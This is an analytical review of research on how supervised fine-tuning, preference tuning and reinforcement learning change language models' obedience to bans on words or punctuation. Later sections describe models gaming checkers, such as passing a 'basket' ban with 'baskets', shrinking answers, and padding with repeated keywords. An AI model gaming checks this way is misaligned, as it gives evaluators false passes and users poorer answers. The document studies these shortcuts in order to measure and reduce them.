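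$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. Across five tuned models, the best scores ranged from 0.51 for Mistral to 0.94 for Qwen3. Scores were generally higher for models that lost more completeness.

A probe could reach those scores even if the model had no plan. Suppose Qwen 2.5 writes 400 words with no ban, 36 when commas are banned and 64 when "the" is banned, in line with the shares in the table. A probe that only recognized which ban was in the prompt could predict most of the variation in length. It would also do best on the models whose answers shrank the most, the same pattern Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found. A more convincing test would be whether a probe can predict which answers come out longer or shorter under the same ban.

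For the base versions of Llama and Qwen 2.5, the best scores were negative (−4.04 and −0.59), which the researchers interpret as evidence that tuning creates the plan. But they used only 30 samples for base models, compared with 120 for tuned ones. With five-fold cross-validation, each base probe was trained on 24 examples, each described by several thousand numbers. A probe can easily fail under those conditions even if the information is there. Base models may also stop more erratically, which would make length hard to predict for reasons unrelated to bans. Running the tuned models' probes on 30 samples would show how much the sample size matters.

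### Whether tuning causes the loss

The main evidence that tuning is responsible comes from giving the same eight bans to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The table shows how completeness changed under each ban, as judged by GPT-4o in side-by-side comparisons of the answers.

| Ban | Llama tuned | Llama base | Qwen tuned | Qwen base | Mistral tuned | Mistral base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
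| Commas | −31% | −18% | −71% | −2% | −24% | −8% |
| Colons | −28% | −9% | −44% | +4% | −17% | −11% |
| Semicolons | −26% | −20% | −41% | +7% | −13% | −10% |
| Lists | −17% | +12% | −18% | +16% | −3% | −6% |
| "The" | −24% | −23% | −51% | +5% | −20% | −24% |
| "However" etc. | −22% | −3% | −36% | −6% | −16% | +1% |
| Commas and colons | −32% | −14% | −71% | +6% | −35% | −15% |
| Commas and lists | −27% | +17% | −51% | +28% | −11% | −16% |
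| Overall | −26% | −8% | −48% | +7% | −17% | −11% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuning creates the fragility. The Qwen results fit that conclusion well, but the Llama and Mistral results are less clear. A ban on "the" reduced completeness almost as much in base Llama as in tuned Llama. Base Mistral lost completeness under seven of the eight bans, and in three cases it lost a larger share than tuned Mistral did.

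Chance could explain many of the base results, since each figure comes from only 40 pairs. With that sample, a 60% win rate for the unrestricted answer has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is compatible with no effect. Base Llama's semicolon result is harder to dismiss as chance, because the unrestricted answer won 75% of the time.

Another reason base models lost less is that their unrestricted answers scored lower to begin with, about 6 out of 10 compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models. An answer that contains few examples can only lose a few. This explains only part of the difference, though. Measured in points instead of percentages, tuned Llama lost 2.3 and base Llama 0.5, while tuned Mistral lost 1.4 and base Mistral 0.7.

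A more serious problem is that the paper reports no compliance rates for base models. If a base model ignored the ban, its two answers would differ only by chance, and the judge would prefer each about half the time. The actual results were close to that, with the unrestricted answer winning 55% of comparisons for base Llama, 45% for base Qwen and 59% for base Mistral. A ban doesn't lower the quality of a model's answers if the model ignores it, so these figures can't show that base models lose less quality than tuned models when they obey.

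The base models did react to some of the instructions. Llama and Qwen improved most under the two bans that mention lists, and both of those prompts also include the sentence "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs." That sentence describes the kind of text to produce, which is useful to a model that continues documents. It may also have helped the tuned models. All three lost less when the prompt banned commas and lists than when it banned only commas, and so did GPT-4o-mini, whose loss fell from 42% to 27%. Telling a model what to write may therefore offset some of the loss caused by telling it what to avoid, although the study didn't test the sentence separately.

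The prompt format is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't describe how the researchers presented the requests to base models. All three base models are small, and none is newer than 2024. Larger size alone doesn't seem to prevent losses in tuned models, since Llama 3.3 70B lost more than Llama 3.1 8B. However, the comparison doesn't include a base version of the 70B model or any recent frontier model, base or tuned.

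The study is good evidence that several tuned models give thinner answers when they obey a simple ban. It measures how much thinner the answers get, not how often the models obey, so it can't show whether tuning made the models better at following prohibitions. An easy first step would be to check the base models' answers for commas, colons and the other forbidden items. The judge could then compare only the answers that avoid those items, which would show whether obeying thins a base model's answers less or whether the base model obeyed less often.

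## What supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning contribute

To see which training stage changed a model's behaviour, researchers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage. They score every checkpoint on the same prompts with the same decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. A stage's gain is the score after it minus the score before it. Comparing only the base model with its tuned version would combine the effects of all the stages in between.

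Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, released checkpoints from every training stage along with their data and code. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, did the same for a newer family of models, so other researchers can run their own tests on both. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares the stages of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. It gives the base models three worked examples to make them answer, in versions with and without list and Markdown formatting. A test of format bans would need the same precaution, since base models imitate their examples.

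### Why subtracting scores isn't enough

The improvement attributed to each training stage depends on the order of the stages. Suppose a base model uses commas in 30 of 100 responses to prompts that forbid them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone would fix 20 of these failures and direct preference optimization (DPO) alone would fix 15, including 10 that SFT would also fix. If SFT comes first, it appears to fix 20 failures and DPO only 5. If DPO comes first, it appears to fix 15 and SFT 10.

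Not all developers run SFT, preference tuning and RL in the same order. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small reasoning model, describes DPO before the first RL run and more SFT between later runs. The later SFT stage also doubled the amount of text the model could handle, and the researchers tested the model at the higher limit. The change in score after that stage therefore reflects both the additional training and the higher limit.

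The training stages also share data. Tülu 3's 8B model was trained on IFEval's kinds of constraint in 29,980 SFT examples, about 85,000 preference pairs and 14,973 RL prompts. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the preference data for the earlier OLMo 2 models reused 117,025 SFT prompts and included another 65,792 prompts with IFEval-style constraints. RL then trained the models on such constraints again. A small gain at the last stage may only mean that the model had already learned most of the material in earlier stages.

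Because SFT is the first stage, its measured effect also includes everything else that changes when a base model starts answering questions. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), OLMo 2 7B failed to recall details from its prompt 194 times in 400 before SFT and 58 times after it. The count fell only slightly further, to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The researchers call these comparisons observational because they don't isolate the effect of any one training method.

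Preference tuning can also change the violation rate by changing answer length, even if the model ignores the ban. The usual preference for long answers can make a model wordier, but Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct to encourage short ones.

### IFEval scores after each stage

The table shows the share of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction under loose scoring. The last two rows come from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which compares an SFT checkpoint directly with an RL checkpoint.

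| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 82.1% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| Tülu 3 405B | 82.4% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Indic-first model, English | 67.7% | – | 83.7% |
| Indic-first model, Hindi | 53.4% | – | 51.3% |

After DPO, the 8B model passed 45 more of the 541 prompts, but the 70B model passed only three more. The 8B model had more room to improve, but its preference data also included 19,890 pairs, absent from the 70B model's data, in which the rejected answer was meant to break a constraint.

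The 70B gains are too small to interpret, because when Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on that model with three random seeds, its average across all their benchmarks ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. They chose the 8B model's final RL checkpoint partly by its IFEval score, which makes the RL gain look a little larger than it would in a typical run. The 405B model's RL stage used only maths problems, so its one-point gain on IFEval didn't come from training on constraints.

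The Tülu 3 scores are from 2024, and newer models score higher. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B reached 93.8% after SFT, DPO and RL, compared with 85.8% for OLMo 2 Instruct 32B. These are final scores, so we can't tell from them which training stage was responsible for the difference.

The table doesn't separate word bans or comma bans from IFEval's other instructions. The test has about 100 outright bans, so the 8B model's 45-prompt gain after DPO could have come entirely from bans or entirely from other instructions. Obedience to bans could even have fallen while other scores rose. The table is evidence about checkable instructions in general, but it can't show which training stage taught a model to obey bans.

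Anyone could get a clearer answer by running IFEval's scoring script on the public checkpoints and comparing the strict scores for the two outright bans.

### What removing data reveals

An ablation tests more directly what a particular kind of training data contributes. Researchers remove the data, repeat the training and compare the two models. Lambert and colleagues ablated several parts of their SFT data, using Tülu 3 8B. They also tested the resulting models on IFEval-OOD, a benchmark with 52 constraints that IFEval doesn't contain.

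| SFT data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.8% | 17.6% |
| Without persona data | 53.6% | 18.0% |
| Without real user conversations | 70.1% | 20.8% |
| Without safety data | 71.0% | 17.6% |
| Without maths data | 70.6% | 18.3% |

GPT-4o wrote the prompts in the persona data from the viewpoints of many imagined people. The data includes the 29,980 constraint examples, which cover all 25 of IFEval's instruction types, and about 255,000 maths and coding examples. The constraint examples probably account for most of the 19-point difference, because removing all the maths data lowered the score by only two points.

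The persona data didn't help with unfamiliar constraints. The IFEval-OOD percentages are consistent with a test of 284 prompts. If so, the model without this data followed one more prompt than the model with it. SFT on these examples seems to have taught the model IFEval's particular constraints, with little improvement in following constraints generally.

Preference tuning transferred better for the 8B model, whose IFEval-OOD score rose from 17.6% to 23.9%, a gain of about 18 prompts. The 70B model's score barely changed, falling from 26.8% to 26.4%. Neither test reports prohibitions separately, so a model could have learned to avoid commas without getting better at avoiding semicolons.

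### Could positive instructions leave bans untaught?

In most SFT examples, the prompt asks for something and the answer provides it. For example, the prompt requests a poem about a lighthouse, and the poem mentions a lighthouse. A model trained only on such examples could learn to include whatever the prompt names, and it would have no examples from which to learn to treat "do not mention a lighthouse" differently.

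Adding prohibitions to the data helps only if the model would otherwise have used the forbidden words. In SFT, the model learns to predict each word of an example answer. Let $p_b$ be the probability it gives to the banned word $b$ at a point where the example uses a different word. The training loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, and $z_b$ is the banned word's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Then:

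$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_b}=p_b$$

Training lowers the banned word's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Suppose the prompt is "Describe a picnic. Do not use the word 'basket'." Training on an answer that packs the food in a canvas bag provides a useful correction because "basket" was a likely word there, while training on an essay on tax law that avoids "basket" has almost no effect.

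Training pushes the model away from the word "basket" equally whether or not the prompt bans it. The model also needs examples of picnics with baskets, from prompts that allow the word, to learn that the ban is the reason to avoid it.

Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, tested models trained on FLAN, an early set of instruction templates that they describe as containing only positive instructions. They added phrases such as "without generating unrelated text" to exam questions and reasoning tasks. A correct answer needs no unrelated text, so these phrases shouldn't affect accuracy. The table shows results averaged over ten synonyms for "unrelated".

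| Model | Exam questions, standard | With phrase | Reasoning tasks, standard | With phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 XL | 47.1% | 46.8% | 33.7% | 30.3% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 52.5% | 49.1% | 41.0% | 33.1% |
| FLAN-UL2 | 53.1% | 48.8% | 34.5% | 20.9% |

Accuracy fell for every model, but the negative wording may not be the cause. When Suzuki and colleagues replaced "text" with "answers", FLAN-UL2's exam score fell by only 1.2 points, and its reasoning score rose slightly. When they used "questions" instead, the exam score fell by 35.1 points to 18.0%, worse than guessing among four options. The scoring required an exact match, so the model probably often failed to give a valid option.

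All these phrases contain "without", so the choice of noun matters a lot. A version with no negation, such as "while generating only relevant text", would have shown whether "without" matters too. The study also measures accuracy on the task, so it can't show how often the models obey a ban. Its results are stronger evidence that FLAN-trained models are sensitive to unfamiliar wording than that positive training data doesn't teach prohibitions.

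More recent SFT data does include prohibitions. If IFEval's 25 instruction types are equally common in Tülu 3's constraint examples, about 2,400 of those examples contain an outright ban on words or commas, which is roughly one in 400 of all Tülu 3's SFT prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 136,833 examples of precise instructions among Olmo 3's roughly 2.1 million SFT examples, but doesn't count the prohibitions separately.

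Experiments that add only prohibitions to SFT data are hard to find. The persona ablation comes closest, but it removed all 25 types of instruction at once. A better test would train two models on the same number of constraint examples, one on prohibitions and the other on requirements, and then give both models prompts that ban words they would normally use.

### Building a preference pair around a ban

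Preference tuning can show the model what breaking a ban looks like. For the picnic prompt, the chosen answer might say, "We carried lunch in a canvas bag", and the rejected one, "We carried lunch in a wicker basket." DPO then trains the model to favour the first over the second. Let $y_c$ be the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy of it from before this stage. The loss for the prompt $x$ is:

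$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_c)-r(y_r)\,]\big),\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$r(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made the answer $y$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss changes with the difference between the two answers. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

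The formula compares whole answers, so the model can learn from any consistent difference between them. If the rejected answers are usually longer and less polite, the model may learn to write shorter, politer answers. Ideally, the only difference between the two answers in a pair is that one obeys the ban and the other breaks it.

Lambert and colleagues built some of their pairs by relaxing a constraint. For a prohibition, the method works like this:

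1. Start with a prompt that contains a ban and an answer that obeys it.
2. Rewrite the prompt to remove or loosen the ban.
3. Generate an answer to the new prompt.
4. Use that answer as the rejected one for the original prompt.

This works only if the new answer contains the forbidden item. Without the ban, a model might still describe a picnic without mentioning a basket, and both answers would then obey the original prompt. Lambert and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite prompts so that the answers would break the original instructions. For a word ban, a simple search could confirm that the new answer contains the banned word.

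For a larger set of pairs, GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one. An answer that breaks a ban can therefore win. If it gets 2 for instruction-following and 5 for everything else, it averages 4.25 and beats an answer that obeys the ban and gets 4 for everything.

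This seems to have happened often. When Lambert and colleagues made about 66,000 more pairs and ran the chosen answers through constraint checkers, only about 26,000 passed. Adding the pairs that passed raised the IFEval score by one point, while adding pairs made by relaxing constraints raised it significantly. For the final 8B model, they used the relaxed pairs and the unchecked judge-selected ones.

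Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs depend on a difference in general ability. The chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model is presumably more likely to obey a ban, but in some pairs both answers will obey it or both will violate it, and Olmo 3 Think then learns from other differences between them.

*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such mixed data more useful by varying $\beta$ for each pair. Language models rated how much the two answers differed and gave a confidence score for that rating, so a clear violation of an instruction could count for more than a slight difference in style. The method beat ordinary DPO on two of four models in a test of general answer quality, but that test doesn't measure obedience to bans.

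### Training a chatbot to avoid a named subject

The clearest evidence that preference tuning can teach a ban comes from the 2024 study by Castricato and colleagues. Their method is a simpler version of constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites answers according to written principles. They made the training data in five steps:

1. GPT-4 listed about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas. One became the forbidden subject and the other the alternative.
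2. Another language model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned and wrote conversations in which the chatbot eventually mentioned the forbidden subject.
3. The same model criticized the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject.
4. The original reply became the rejected answer, and the rewritten one became the chosen answer.
5. Automatic filters removed conversations in which the original reply didn't mention the subject or the rewritten one still did.

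The result was 162,000 conversations. The researchers held back 2% of the subject pairs for testing. They trained two chat models, OpenHermes 7B and 13B, with DPO and compared them with the same models without DPO, as well as with Llama-2-13B-Chat and GPT-4. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject, with relative suppression calculated from the rounded rates.

| Model | Mentions without a ban | Mentions with a ban | Relative suppression |
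|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% | −9% |
| OpenHermes-7B after DPO | 34% | 17% | 50% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% | 0% |
| OpenHermes-13B after DPO | 34% | 15% | 56% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% | 61% |

Before DPO, the ban had no useful effect on either OpenHermes model. Afterwards, it cut mentions by at least half, while the rate of mentions without a ban barely changed. The models had therefore learned to respond to the ban rather than to avoid these subjects in general. They also responded to bans on subjects not in their training data. Scores on general benchmarks changed little.

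The test was still similar to the training data in other ways. The same process produced both sets of conversations, and every prompt named an alternative subject. The models may have learned to switch to that alternative, which would help less with a plain instruction such as "do not discuss prices". Castricato and colleagues leave bans on whole categories, or on several subjects at once, to future work.

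The strongest models in MOSAIC's 2025 tests almost never used a banned keyword, but avoiding a keyword is easier than avoiding every indirect mention of a subject.

### Reversing the preference

One way to stop a model from learning the wrong difference is to use the same kind of answer as good in one prompt and bad in another. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, did this by altering the constraints in each prompt. Their method would allow four kinds of change to the picnic prompt:

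| Altered instruction | Effect on the acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Do not use "basket" or "blanket" | Some become unacceptable |
| Use "basket" at most once | More become acceptable |
| Do not use "blanket" | Some remain acceptable, others change |
| Use "basket" | None remain acceptable |

The last change gives the clearest contrast, because an answer that mentions a canvas bag is chosen when the prompt bans "basket" but rejected when the prompt requires it. A model that has only learned to prefer short answers or a certain tone will get one of these pairs wrong.

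Li and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,000 pairs. They compared their method with rejection sampling, which pairs successful and unsuccessful answers to the same prompt without changing the instructions. In both methods, the good answers came from a stronger model, DeepSeek v3.1. The table shows how often the trained models followed every instruction in a prompt.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
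|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.5% | 50.9% |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7% | 24.8% | 46.2% |
| Altered constraints, from IFEval | 90.7% | 32.0% | 55.4% |
| Altered constraints, from IFBench | 82.2% | 34.9% | 57.5% |

Rejection sampling did much worse, so good answers from a stronger model can't be the only cause of the gains. The 90.7% is limited evidence that the skill transfers, because training used 433 of IFEval's 541 prompts and the test used the other 108, which contain the same types of instruction. The model trained on prompts from IFBench, a newer benchmark with different constraints, still gained 11 points on IFEval, which is better evidence.

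When Li and colleagues left out the changes that make every earlier answer unacceptable, the IFEval score fell from 90.7% to 82.9%, a larger drop than from removing any other kind of change. This suggests that direct opposites, such as banning and requiring the same word, are especially useful. However, the scores combine all types of constraint. At IFEval's usual rate, only about 20 of the 108 test prompts would contain an outright ban on words or commas, too few for a precise estimate even if bans were scored separately.

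### Obeying the ban, suiting the checker or writing less

Supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning can raise a model's score on prohibitions without making it better at obeying them. The model may present its answers in a way that suits the checker, or it may write less, and these two sources of improvement need different tests.

| Possible gain | Example with a ban on "basket" | How to test for it |
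|---|---|---|
| Obeying the ban | Uses a bag when "basket" is banned, but a basket otherwise | Run the prompt with and without the ban |
| Suiting the checker | Drops the opening "Here is a picnic without a basket" | Compare strict, loose and human verdicts |
| Writing less | Describes the picnic in two sentences instead of ten | Measure length and uses per 1,000 words |

The Pink Elephants study has the strongest evidence of a real gain in obedience, because it tested both models with the ban and without it. But it doesn't report reply length, so the trained models may also have written less when a ban was present.

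Comparing strict and loose scores can show whether a model improved merely by removing awkward openings, closings or asterisks. Between SFT and RL, the Indic-first model's English score rose by 16.5 points under strict scoring and 16.1 under loose scoring, so these changes explain very little of the gain. The comparison wouldn't detect other ways of satisfying a checker, such as using a banned word in the plural.

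Researchers could do all these checks at once with the public Tülu 3 checkpoints. They could run the base model and the three later checkpoints on 200 prompts, with and without a ban on a word the models often use. This would take only 1,600 answers and would show how much each training stage changed obedience, wording and length.

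## What reinforcement learning against checkers contributes

Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning train a model on answers that exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes new answers as it trains, and a checker scores them. The model therefore gets feedback on the forbidden words it actually uses, but the checker also rewards every answer that it wrongly passes.

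### From sixteen answers to one update

Most of the studies in this section use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For the prompt "Describe a picnic. Do not use the word 'basket'", it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 16. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. The checker searches each answer for "basket".
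3. Answers without the word get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
5. An update makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 gives each answer an "advantage", which sets the direction and size of its update. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

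The table shows the advantages for a group of 16.

| Answers that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If all the answers in a group pass or all of them fail, the model learns nothing from that group. For example, if a prompt banned "marmalade" in an essay about tax law, all 16 answers would pass and there would be no update. With RLVR, the model therefore learns only from bans that it obeys in some of a group's answers and breaks in others.

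If the forbidden word "basket" appears once in a 200-word answer, the update makes all 200 words less likely in that context. Training singles out the forbidden word only over many groups of answers, because harmless words appear in both passing and failing answers.

A prompt with several instructions also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. An all-or-nothing reward gives zero both to an answer that breaks only the ban and to one that breaks every instruction. If the reward is a sum or average over the instructions, an answer can break the ban and still score above the group's average by following the others.

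### A model rewarded by IFEval's own checker

Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *AM-Thinking-v1*, describe training a reasoning model with the strict version of IFEval's own code. An answer earned a reward of 1 only if it followed every instruction in the prompt. The RL training began with maths and programming, and a second stage added 5,000 instruction-following prompts and 15,000 general chat prompts, whose answers a separate model rated for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. They also removed GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, to allow larger changes.

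The reported results cover maths, programming and chat, but not IFEval. If the model scored 95% on IFEval, and IFEval's prompts weren't in its training data, the score would show that it can follow familiar types of instruction in new prompts. That is useful evidence for comma bans, because the checker and a reader almost always agree about commas.

If a model were trained against IFEval's checkers, its IFEval score would be weaker evidence that it obeys word bans. The checker passes "baskets" under a ban on "basket", so training would reward that answer and the test would pass it too, leaving the error undetected. The score also wouldn't show whether the model obeys a ban on semicolons, which IFEval doesn't include.

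### IFBench's new constraints

IFBench tests whether models can follow checkable instructions that they haven't practised. Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues introduced it in July 2025 in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Its 300 prompts combine 58 new constraints with real, previously unpublished user requests. People checked that each constraint suited its request. The researchers also wrote 29 separate constraints, called IFTrain, so that developers could train on those and test on the 58.

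At the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit IFEval's 25 instruction types. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because many of IFBench's new constraints are also harder. For example, one requires alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables.

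Their training experiments are better evidence. Models trained on ranges separate from the tested ones consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the tested ranges. For example, a model trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences would be tested with limits of 1 to 20. Another experiment gradually added IFEval's 25 instruction types to the 29 new ones used in training. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, but the IFBench score changed much less.

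IFEval performance dropped most when training left out all the keyword instructions or all the length instructions. Training on other instructions therefore didn't fully replace training on keywords. The keyword group includes both bans and requirements, though, so the drop may not come from the bans.

The training and test sets contain quite different prohibitions:

| IFTrain, for training | IFBench, for testing |
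|---|---|
| No use of a keyword taken from the prompt | No spaces or other whitespace |
| No full stops anywhere | No explanation after choosing an option, listing dates or writing a quiz |
| No exclamation marks anywhere | No word more than a set number of times |
| No repeated words | No two neighbouring words with the same first letter |
| Nothing before a repeated request, and no answer to it | The same, but with the request's first word changed |
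| Nothing after the closing word, not even punctuation | No output except one given sentence |

The keyword ban is probably the most useful of these for training. A prompt might ask for a history of the bicycle but forbid the word "bicycle", which most models would use often. A group of answers is then more likely to contain both passes and failures.

The IFBench test has no outright ban on a chosen word, letter or punctuation mark, though one constraint limits a paragraph to words with a single type of vowel, which rules out the other vowels. With one or two constraints per prompt, each constraint appears only about five to ten times on average. Even a very high score would therefore be weak evidence about whether a model avoids a word when told to.

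### What RLVR adds on familiar and new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues trained several models on combinations of constraints from IFTrain and IFEval. The table shows the share of prompts in which each model followed every instruction. The base models have no scores from before training because they had no chat template.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
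|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2, tuned | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2% | – | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | – | 87.8% | – | 53.7% |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4% | – | 46.6% |

The skill transfers only partly to new constraints. RLVR removed 59% of Tülu's failures on IFEval and 26% of its failures on IFBench. Tülu's accuracy on IFEval's mixed keyword group rose from 79.3% to 95.4%, so it may well have become better at passing the forbidden-word checker.

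The extra prompts account for only part of the gains. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained Tülu with DPO on the same prompts, using the same checkers to choose the good and bad answers.

| Starting checkpoint | Extra training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| After DPO | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| After DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

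GRPO's advantage was 9 or 10 points on the familiar test but only 1 to 3 points on the new one, IFBench. When training started from the later checkpoint, the difference on IFBench was about four prompts out of 300. GRPO, which lets the model learn from its own attempts, was clearly better for the constraints the model practised, but there is only weak evidence that it was better for others.

### How training rewards a false pass

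Suppose the checker for the picnic prompt matches only the whole word "basket". Of 16 answers, eight use "basket", four use only "baskets", three use a canvas bag, and one is just "We ate in the park." The checker passes the last eight, so they all get the same advantage.

A standard result shows where such training leads if it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the starting model, $r(y)$ as the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the best possible model satisfies:

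$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Two answers with the same reward keep the same ratio to each other. If the penalty is weak enough for the failing answers to disappear almost completely, the others expand to fill their place:

| Answer | Checker | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses "basket" | Fails | 50% | 0% |
| Uses only "baskets" | Passes | 25% | 50% |
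| Uses a canvas bag | Passes | 19% | 38% |
| "We ate in the park." | Passes | 6% | 13% |

The violation rate measured by the checker falls from 50% to 0%. A reader who counts "baskets" as a violation would see a fall from 75% to 50%. Training has made the model more obedient, but it has also doubled the share of answers that evade the ban with "baskets", from 25% to 50%. Real training won't keep the proportions this exactly, and "baskets" could spread further if the model produces it more readily than an alternative that respects the ban.

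Reinforcement learning against checkers also favors short answers. At the pass rates calculated earlier, 82% for 100 words and 37% for 500, short answers in a large group split evenly between the two lengths would have an average advantage of +0.46 and long ones −0.46. The model therefore learns to write less, even though length is not part of the reward. Adding more bans to the prompt strengthens the effect unless another instruction sets a minimum length.

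A minimum length doesn't guarantee a real answer either. Pyatkin and colleagues show a trained model's response to a maths problem about the price of flowers, in which the prompt also required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never worked out the price. Text like that would satisfy almost any ban on words other than those keywords.

### Higher compliance and poorer answers

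*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often trained models take shortcuts. Its test prompts, called trip wires, each make a particular shortcut easy to detect. If a prompt asks for a title in double angle brackets and gives "<<title>>" as an example, a model might copy the example. The other shortcuts were empty list entries, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. Models trained with the basic reward took at least one shortcut on 14.53% of the trip wires.

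In all these shortcuts, the model fakes something the prompt requires, and none involves a ban, but the same method would work for bans. Researchers could reward a model when a whole-word search finds no "basket" in its answer, and separately count how often its answers contain "baskets". Guo and colleagues point out that this count must stay out of the reward, since the model could otherwise learn to satisfy that check too.

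In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning against checkers affects answer quality. They trained four versions of Qwen3 and Tülu 3 8B on prompts with up to five constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. On average, the IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of how well the answers addressed the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a model that used to ignore a difficult constraint now has to write around it. But this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model also did worse on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality that doesn't add IFBench-style constraints to its requests. Its score fell from 33.5% to 21.3% after RLVR.

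The training also hurt Qwen3 1.7B on other instruction-following benchmarks. Without reasoning, its score on ComplexBench's lexical constraints, which include keyword rules, fell from 57.5% to 49.7%. Part of this drop may come from thin answers, since ComplexBench counts missing parts as failures. Still, the result shows that earning more reward from the training checkers doesn't always improve compliance elsewhere.

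The public Olmo 3 checkpoints show the same trade-off. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the model scored higher on IFBench after RLVR but gave poorer answers. Olmo 3's RL stage also covers other tasks, so the controlled runs are better evidence about the cause.

Among leading models in late 2026, higher IFBench scores also tend to go with lower answer quality. Yoon and colleagues found that all the models they compared answered plain requests well, but that adding a constraint lowered the quality of their answers, most of all for the models with the highest IFBench scores. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis rates instruction following by IFBench scores alone, so a model can move up such a ranking while its answers become less useful.

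### Adding a judge or a quality score

Guo and colleagues added a language-model judge to the reward. The judge infers the user's intent and checks whether the answer meets it. An answer gets the reward only if it passes both the judge and the ordinary checks. This cut the shortcut rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. With the full method, Qwen2.5 7B's strict IFEval score rose from 72.6% to 83.7%, and its average hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench rose from 52.0% to 56.1%. The method also selects prompts that a model passes only some of the time, so the judge may not account for all of the gains.

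Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model, which gives each answer a quality score. If $V$ is the checker's reward and $S$ the quality score, the final reward is:

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

The quality score can therefore never rescue an answer that fails every check. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B.

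| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Checker only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Checker and quality score | 86.1% | 30.0% | 31.6% |

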